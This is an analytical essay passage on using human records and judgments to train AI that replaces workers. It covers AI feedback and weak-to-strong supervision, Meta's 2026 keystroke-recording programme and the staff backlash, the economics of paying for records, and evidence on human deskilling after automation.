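Developers have used predicted human judgment on a very large scale, though usually without random checks by people. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a model to predict contractors' rankings of replies, then used it to score replies that no person ever read. The contractors gave their rankings during training and did not review a random sample of live decisions, so OpenAI could not use those rankings to tell how well the predictions held up later.

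The next step was to replace many of the people who supply the judgments. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model judges another model's answers against a "constitution", a set of principles written by people. AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback and can cover harder tasks and more data. Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that it works even when the judge and the model being trained started as the same model. But a judge with the same origin may share the other model's blind spots, as several copies trained on the same records do. People still write the principles, but they see only a small part of how the judge applies them.

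The closest large test of amplification with real people was a 2021 OpenAI project that trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. People wrote and compared summaries of short passages, and the model then learned to summarise the summaries until a single one covered the book. A person could judge each step without reading the whole book. The results were usually sensible, but only about one in twenty was as good as the average summary by a human reader. Splitting a book into passages is also easier than splitting a transit plan into questions, because the passages are already there.

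Other researchers study the learning step separately by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak models to supervise better than any one of them could alone, and reports significant gains, including on questions unlike those in training. Researchers often measure success by the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a strong model that scores 70% with only the weak teacher's supervision has recovered half the gap.

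In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. A group of Claude agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they had closed almost all of the remaining gap. The agents could improve so quickly because the researchers knew the correct answers and could use them to calculate a score. If people can't judge a system's work, nobody has those answers, and the agents would have no score to improve.

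## The people whose work is recorded: consent, pay and the reason to hold back

A system that copies people's actions or learns to predict their verdicts needs people to supply the examples. An employer can install a recorder on its employees' computers or pay people to make records. Both groups may be helping to end their own jobs, and they usually know it. Their response affects premise 1, because a record contains what the work requires only if the people doing the work are willing to show it.

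### What Meta recorded

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, it logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took periodic screenshots to show what the person was responding to. It covered full-time employees and contingent workers, and ran on their work laptops in approved programs such as Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code, but not on their phones.

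Meta said it wanted the data to train AI agents to do office tasks. In its announcement, quoted in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026), the company explained that models were good at research and programming but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. Meta promised to use the data only for training, not for judging anyone's performance.

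The top-rated reply asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". Staff saw a pop-up asking them to enable the tool, but because they could not refuse, it was closer to a notice than a request. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* points out that Meta's employees agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join. Most of them agreed before this programme existed.

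The timing made the backlash worse, because Meta was also cutting jobs. TVN24's *System śledzenia aktywności. Meta ustępuje pod naciskiem pracowników*, drawing on the BBC, reports that Meta had already laid off about 2,000 people in 2026 and announced in April that it would cut another 10% of its staff, or about 8,000. *Meta faces employee backlash over tracking tool* (2026) reports that those cuts followed within weeks and that Meta cited its push into AI. The recordings can't have caused the cuts, because recording had only just begun. But employees had just learned that Meta wanted fewer staff and wanted their help building agents that could do office work.

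The recorder also collected more than the announcement suggested. In May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and that some employees used up a month's home internet allowance within days. It captured the contents of emails and direct messages sent to American staff, wherever the sender was. A Meta spokesperson said the tool focused on how people use computers, not on the content of their screens. That distinction is hard to maintain, because an agent can learn to operate a dropdown menu from clicks alone but needs to see what the employee was reading to learn which option to choose.

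One employee made a similar point in a post after analysing the tool's log files with Anthropic's Claude. According to her analysis, which colleagues repeated, Meta had attached the recorder to its existing security software, so it could collect code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She also said it stored this data unencrypted. She thought the data was enough to train "an AI that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do next. Meta's spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss the specific claims. Two other employees said her post later disappeared.

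### The petition, the pauses and the leak

Employees protested with memes, flyers and a petition. In the petition, reproduced as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they demanded that Meta stop collecting "computer-use" data for training, and complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review when they asked for one. More than 1,500 people had signed by early June, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), and the total later passed 1,800.

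Meta made some concessions on 2 June. *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) reports that staff could now pause the recorder for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who wrote the memo, maintained that the privacy protections had gone through "several layers of risk review". He and the petitioners could both be right if Meta carried out reviews but did not share them.

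The pauses also affect what a system could learn. People are most likely to stop the recorder when they handle something sensitive, such as a salary dispute or a colleague's medical leave. The remaining recordings show plenty of routine work but little of the work that needs the most tact. Exemptions would have a similar effect if the people who asked for them did different jobs from those who didn't.

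The protesters still wanted Meta to scrap the programme. Three weeks later, Meta paused it to investigate a security failure. On 22 June, Paul and Singh of Reuters reported that the collected data had been accessible to everyone at Meta. Bosworth had earlier assured a security engineer that the data was "tightly controlled". It included private conversations, information about staff performance, and the full text of prompts. One employee wrote that thousands of people, including the writer, had opened personal tax and medical records on their work computers. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

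Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and said taking part would be optional if it returned. According to Mathur, it had not returned by mid-September. In a leaked recording from July, Bosworth said the campaign against the programme had made the company worse.

Nobody outside Meta knows whether the recordings trained a model. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, citing Business Insider, reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used them for its latest models. That same month, Bosworth told a staff meeting that the data had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements could be true, because researchers may have trained an experimental model on the recordings, or used them to find out where agents go wrong, without adding them to the models Meta released. Meta has not explained how the recordings were useful, so its programme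 does not help us judge how much such recordings improve an agent.

### What the law allows

In the United States, an employer can do most of this legally. According to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*, there is no federal privacy act, though some states, including California, Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. Employers in those states still don't need permission, so an employee who objects can usually only complain or leave. Federal wiretapping law restricts the interception of messages but generally allows it when one party has consented, and a clause signed on joining the company can count as consent.

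California gives employees somewhat more. Since 2023, its consumer privacy act has let people who work for large companies ask what personal information their employer holds about them and, with exceptions, have it deleted. American labour law also protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union, and the Meta petition is the kind of action it covers. Stephens (2026) reports in *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* that American lawmakers are pushing for restrictions on how employers monitor staff.

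The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, disclose what it collects, and meet strict conditions for sensitive data such as health information. An employee's consent is rarely a valid basis, because someone who fears for her job can't freely refuse. The employer would probably have to argue that its legitimate interest in the recordings outweighs the employee's interest in privacy.

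It would also have to satisfy *purpose limitation*, which restricts a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that employees write chat messages to do their jobs, and that feeding these messages into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. A company could try to avoid the objection by announcing in advance that it will train a model on the messages, but it would still need a legal basis.

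Meta left its European employees out of the programme, but if someone in Dublin wrote to a colleague in California, the recorder on the colleague's laptop captured the message. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that European employees' data was outside the tool's "primary purpose". Sardeli thought even indirect capture could break the law.

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Meta told staff that it would separate the recordings from information identifying the employee, and so could not find or delete one person's data. If the recordings were anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to them. But removing an employee's name from a log does not make it anonymous if it still contains her emails. Erasure is even harder after training, because deleting a recording does not remove its influence on the model.

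Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist whom TechTarget interviewed, goes further and says that the EU, and Germany in particular, would not allow surveillance on this scale. That probably overstates the law, since the GDPR does not ban such recording outright and much would depend on how the employer did it. German employers that have a works council must also reach agreement with it before they introduce equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour. Staff there can therefore bargain over a recorder before it is switched on, whereas Meta's American employees had to do so afterwards.

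### Paying people for their records

AI developers also buy records of skilled work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build the kind of financial models that banks assign to junior staff. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said the same month that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 2,200 people working full time.

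Payment makes consent much more convincing, because a former banker can turn the work down and lose nothing she already has. But she can consent only for herself. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI had asked contractors to upload real assignments from their current or earlier jobs, so that OpenAI could measure its agents against human professionals. The contractors were supposed to remove confidential information first, but one who misjudges what is confidential might break an old contract. Their employers had not agreed to share anything, and neither had their clients, who are in much the same position as the Dublin employee whose message reached a recorded laptop.

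MIT Technology Review reported in April 2026 that bosses were telling some technology workers in China to document their own workflows so that AI agents could take them over. Colleague Skill, a software project billed as turning a co-worker's skills and habits into instructions for an agent, spread widely on Chinese social media that month. Its creator made it as a spoof, but many readers recognised their own workplace in it.

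### When it pays to hold back

Suppose the help desk has 20 employees, who each earn £2,000 a month and answer 50 requests a day. The shop offers each of them 50p for every request they record over three months. With 60 working days, that comes to 3,000 records and £1,500. Now suppose the records allow the shop to replace an employee, who then needs six months to find a similar job. She loses £12,000 in wages. If $P$ is the payment, $L$ the lost wages, and $q$ the amount by which selling her records raises her chance of losing the job, she gains only if

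$$P > qL.$$

Here $q$ has to be below 12.5%. If she is the only one who knows how to handle customs claims, her records could decide whether she keeps her job. She should then refuse anything less than about £4 a record, which is eight times the shop's price.

If all 20 employees do much the same work, her records hardly matter, because the shop can train its system on the others' records. Refusing might lower her chance of losing her job by one percentage point, which is worth £120. She is better off taking the £1,500, and so is each of the other 19. If they all sell and the shop then replaces them, together they receive £30,000 and lose £240,000 in wages. If they all refuse, each gives up £1,500 but keeps her job, at least until the shop finds records elsewhere.

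This is why the petition at Meta mattered more than 1,800 separate refusals would have. The shop and its employees may also be able to reach a bargain. The shop would save £480,000 a year in wages, so it could cover everyone's losses in full and still save money within the first year, as long as the system costs little to run. But it has no reason to pay more once it has the records, so the employees would need a promise beforehand, such as a guaranteed redundancy payment or a share of the savings.

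Employees who can't refuse to be recorded may still be able to hold something back. They could pause the recorder before handling an unusual request, write up a simplified version of their method, or even spoil the record with pointless steps or wrong reasons. More than a century ago, Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", complained that workers paid by the piece deliberately worked slowly together because they expected employers to cut the rate if they saw how fast the job could be done. Workers whose records may train their replacements have even more to lose, because they could lose the job itself.

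Spoiling records is probably less effective than leaving things out, which is harder to correct. If a few employees add random mistakes, training on everyone's records will mostly average them out, as it does ordinary slips. But if all 20 employees stop recording before they check a suspicious refund, collecting ten times as many records will add nothing about spotting fraud. A test on saved records won't reveal the gap either, because the test records have the same one. The manager would see the system stall at, say, 70% coverage and might blame rare kinds of request, as in the Zipf example.

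Press reports describe open resistance at Meta and less open resistance in China. According to MIT Technology Review, a product manager in Beijing published a tool that rewrites workflow documents in vague language, so that they look complete but are of little use to an agent. The tool's popularity suggests that many workers were tempted to do this, but it doesn't show how many did.

Former bankers have less reason to hold back, because they no longer have the jobs that the records might replace. People who have left a trade are therefore likely to be franker with a buyer than those still in it, though their knowledge goes out of date. The junior bankers who could lose their jobs receive none of the $150 an hour.

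### A rule for paying what a contribution is worth

Ought had considered the more basic problem of how to pay fairly for small contributions when nobody knows what each is worth. Its 2017 plan for automating conversations needed people to edit shared notes. In Ought's *Dialog Markets*, users pledge money towards their questions, and a market divides it among the people and programs whose edits helped. The paid edits are also training data, and the payments could serve as a score for reinforcement learning, which Ought expected to be necessary to exceed human performance. A program could use its expected payment to decide when to abstain, which would give the market a rough version of premise 3.

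Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* illustrates the problem with someone who has $100 to spend on improving a Wikipedia page and receives about 500 edits. Some change a single character and others rewrite whole passages. The average payment would be 20 cents, which is far less than it costs to study an edit properly. Ought's baseline solution has two steps:

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, evaluate the contribution in depth and decide what reward $r$ it deserves.
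2. Pay $r/\varepsilon$ if it was evaluated, and nothing otherwise.

The expected payment is then

$$\varepsilon \times \frac{r}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon) \times 0 = r.$$

Suppose a help-desk employee contributes 100 notes worth £2 each, and a thorough check costs £20. Checking every note would cost £2,000 in order to pay out £200. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the shop checks one note on average, at a cost of £20, and pays £200 for it. If the employee can't tell which note the shop will check, she has a reason to do all of them well. This is close to Christiano's coin toss, with pay in place of a prediction, and Ought credits conversations with him for the idea.

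The rule therefore solves the problem of supervision, since the shop can spend as little as it likes on checking without changing anyone's average pay. But it makes what each person actually receives depend heavily on chance. The standard deviation of the payment for a single note is $r\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, or about £20 on a note worth £2. The employee with 100 notes has a 37% chance of receiving nothing. If she wrote 10,000 notes, she would expect £20,000 and usually receive within about £2,000 of that, but few people could wait that long to be paid.

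Ought acknowledged that real workers dislike this much risk. Its refinement pays the true reward for notes that the shop checks and a predicted reward for the rest. The predictor could use the author's past rewards or other people's votes. People would then try to please the predictor. Ought's example is a news forum that begins to reward length because long comments get the best ratings, and soon fills up with long, poor comments. Ought suggested gathering more information whenever a prediction is uncertain, and paying people whose votes turn out to be informative. It presented all this as a plan and gave no test results.

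Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would not remove the reason to hold back. The reward $r$ measures what a contribution is worth to the payer. Ought notes that a fair price must also cover what the work costs the person doing it, and says that it considered only the payer's side. For the help-desk employee, that cost includes the chance of losing £12,000 in wages. If a record costs her £4, a rule that pays her 50p on average because the record is worth 50p to the shop gives her no reason to accept.

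The rule also has trouble with damage and omissions. If the shop never pays an employee less than zero, she risks only the pay for a record when she spoils it. At a 1% chance of checking, deterring £50 of damage would take a £5,000 fine, which she might not be able to pay. A reviewer who reads a record closely can judge what is in it but may not notice that the employee left out how she spots a false claim, unless the reviewer already knows how to spot one.

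The shop could instead pay her according to how well the trained system later handles her kind of request. That would reward complete records, but her best records would also end her job, so the payment would have to at least match the wages she expects to lose. For the whole help desk, those wages total £240,000, eight times what the shop offered.

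## What happens to human skill after the handover

Premise 5 is that people can take the work back if something goes wrong. The shop's 20 employees each answer 50 requests a day, so once the system covers 95% of the 1,000 daily requests, one employee can answer the rest. If the system breaks down, she can answer only 50, and 950 requests a day go unanswered until the shop finds more staff. It is harder to know whether she, and anyone the shop brings back, can still do the work well after a year or two away from it.

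### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic reasons for doubt. Bainbridge was a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators usually end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

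An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills she no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when she has to take over. Her knowledge of the process also gets harder to recall the less she uses it, and she doesn't know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so she needs more skill than usual.

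Monitoring the computer is also hard for the operator. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can signal problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also can't check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide better or faster than she does. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

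The better the automation works, the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training. She also raised a concern that applies directly to a gradual handover. An automated plant relies on skills that its first supervisors learned by running it by hand, and later operators cannot be expected to have those skills.

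### What later experiments support

The strongest evidence concerns people who monitor automated systems. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. They report that more automation lightens people's workload but makes them less aware of the situation and more likely to miss a failure. They also cite evidence that people respond more slowly when taking back control if they are doing something else or feel no time pressure. Both conditions apply to an employee who does other work until the system calls her. Vu and colleagues warn that most of this research concerns physical control, often in emergencies, and may not fully apply to office work.

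Evidence on lost skill is more mixed. In 2014 Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. However, Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study found that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. If office work follows the pattern Casner found, an employee would remember which buttons issue a refund but would be slower to notice that a request is suspicious.

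### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark likely growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced this software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared roughly three months before its introduction with three months after.

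| | Examinations | Share that found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After the doctors got the AI software, their adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The software seems to help if we compare only the last two rows, but even with it the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance.

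Other causes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates had partly been luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

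Even if AI caused the fall, lost skill is a doubtful explanation. To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in three months, but this also counts against the doctors having forgotten how to spot adenomas. A lapse in attention fits better, and they suggest something similar, that people who rely on the software may become less motivated and focused without it. This is closer to Bainbridge's point about watching than to her point about unused skill.

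In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues described the change as "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who can rely on the software to point out growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a clinic does not preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

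A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved even when working without AI, and the others neither improved nor got worse. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners and had some of the software's developers on its team.

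*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on the Japanese data, reports that doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without the software, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths. If that is right, a rising detection rate could hide a decline in the most important skill, finding large adenomas and cancers. The patients were matched, not randomly assigned, so the difference needs confirming.

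### Learning a skill with an assistant

Beginners who learn with an assistant may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A random half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

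According to Anthropic, developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the developers without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone. Finding errors is the skill an engineer most needs when reviewing AI-written code.

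Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four developers let it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have done better anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

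*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, against 74% for the others, and skipped more. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

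Most of the harm in the second experiment occurred among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same share as people who never had the assistant. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, people chose how to use the assistant.

These experiments were short, about an hour for the programmers and 15 minutes for the people solving fractions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. This is a correlation, and people who were losing interest may have turned to AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments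 repeatedly find that AI help can improve immediate results while leaving people's unaided ability flat or lower, but they don't prove that this is happening at scale. Companies collect plenty of data on how people use their existing skills but very little on whether they are gaining new ones.

### A call centre where people kept what they learned

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company introduced an AI assistant to them at different times, so the study could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant had learned from past conversations and suggested replies, which the agents could choose whether to use.

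Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft, the gain was 34% for novices and the least skilled, and close to zero for experienced and highly skilled agents. According to AI Native Landscape's summary of the study, agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The researchers attribute this to the system picking up the best agents' habits and passing them on to newcomers.

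The assistant sometimes went down without warning, which allowed a rough test of premise 5. During these outages, agents were still more productive than they had been before they had the assistant. They had apparently learned from reading its suggestions, the opposite of what happened to the people solving fractions.

The difference may come from what people had to do. A call-centre agent reads a suggested reply, judges whether it suits the customer, sends it or writes her own, and sees how the customer responds. She does this hundreds of times, which resembles working beside a good colleague. A person who types "answer?" and copies the result gets no such practice. A handover ends the agent's practice too, because once the system replies without her, she no longer reads its suggestions. The outages were also temporary, so we can't infer from them how agents would cope after a year in which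 the system had handled everything.

### When the records stop coming

In the same study, the best agents followed the system's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. When an agent sends a suggested reply, the trace records something the system could already produce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that with fewer original contributions from the most skilled workers, later versions of the model may be less effective at solving new problems (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

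A help desk that has automated everything produces no new human traces. Suppose, as before, that each kind of request lasts two years before a new one replaces it. A system that stops learning is then out of date on half of all requests after a year. A language model can handle most new kinds if someone updates the written policies, so assume that only a fifth of new kinds need an example from an experienced employee. The system would still lack examples for 10% of requests after one year and 20% after two. It may answer those requests anyway, and its confidence is a poor guide to whether the answers are right.

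Fading skill can also make the system look better than it is. Suppose the system gets 2% of requests wrong, and a reviewer who reads a sample of finished requests spots nine out of ten errors. The shop then measures an error rate of 1.8%. If the reviewer gets out of practice and spots only half of the errors, the measured rate falls to 1%. The manager may respond by giving the system more work, even though only the reviewer has changed. If the shop also trains the system on the reviewer's verdicts, the system learns to treat the errors she missed as correct answers.

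People may replace some of the missing records with other kinds of records. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI allowed them to do that they couldn't do before. In their own accounts, they learned new skills from it and wrote down their tacit knowledge as instructions and standards for it to follow. These documents may teach a system more than a log of clicks would, but they contain only what a developer can put into words. Systems that learn from results also need fewer human examples, but only where a program can check the result.

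The published version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), adds that the gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which most agents had seldom seen but which came up often enough across the company to train the system. For the rarest problems, there may be too few examples for either the agents or the system to learn from.

### Fewer beginners

Beginners often become experts by working on the easy cases that a system takes over first. Suppose a company has 100 expert engineers, loses five a year to retirement and hires five beginners a year, who need five years to become experts. If it stops hiring, the number of experts holds steady for five years, because the beginners it already has replace the people who retire, and starts to fall in the sixth. If the company notices at the end of that year and starts hiring five a year again, the number still drops to 70 before the first new experts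 are ready, and it stays there unless the company hires more than that.

Employers appear to be hiring fewer young people for this kind of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The first version of this Stanford study, in 2025, used payroll records and reported a relative fall of 13%, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

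Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, also suit remote work. Beginners are harder to train at a distance, so employers may have begun to prefer experienced staff for reasons that have little to do with AI. The 2025 version still found a fall after it left out occupations suited to remote work, which counts against this explanation. The test is not decisive, though, because it also left out many of the most exposed jobs. The call-centre tool helped novices most, which could make them more attractive to hire, but that study's data could not show what happened to hiring.

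The cause matters for policy, but much less for premise 5, because a company that trains fewer beginners for any reason will have fewer experts later. The same could happen outside companies. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting how newcomers enter open-source software through Google Summer of Code, which pairs them with mentors, and that mentors matter more as a result.

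### What it costs to stay in practice

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. On the help desk, suppose the shop moves its 20 employees to other jobs but wants all of them ready to return. Each answers five requests a day without help. The human share can then never fall below

$$\frac{\text{people} \times \text{requests each}}{\text{all requests}} = \frac{20 \times 5}{1{,}000} = 10\%.$$

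That is the work of two employees, or £48,000 a year, a tenth of the wage bill the shop hoped to save. If people get 3% of these requests wrong and the system would get 2% wrong, practice would also add one mistake a day. Nobody knows whether five requests a day are enough to keep an employee in practice. Choosing the requests at random, as Christiano proposed for checking a system's predictions, would supply fresh traces as well as practice, provided the employees do not see the system's answer first. But at his rate of one case in 100,000, this shop would consult someone only once every 100 days, too rarely to keep anyone in practice.

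When doctors practice without the software to maintain their skills, patients bear the risk. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the software off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred when the software was off. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the software improved detection among doctors of every skill level in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. A hospital that switches the software off for practice would therefore probably miss some adenomas in order to protect patients if the software later fails. But if the letter about the Japanese data is right about large growths and cancers, some patients may be better off without the software.

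People can practice on simulators without their mistakes harming anyone. Help desk employees could work through the thousands of old traces already on file and compare their answers with what a colleague did at the time. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

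Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In an early trial run of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the developers told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An employee with a queue of requests and a system that can answer them has an even stronger reason to cheat, and recording her screen to check whether she practised would bring back the objections Meta's staff raised.

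Assistants could give hints instead of answers. This is consistent with the results for people who used AI that way, but it slows the work that employers bought the software to speed up. Training beginners on work the system could already do is also slow. The shop pays for years of slower work, and a rival can then hire the trained employee for slightly more. Each shop would prefer that the others did the training, so a shop that wants experienced people in ten years can't count on hiring them from other shops.
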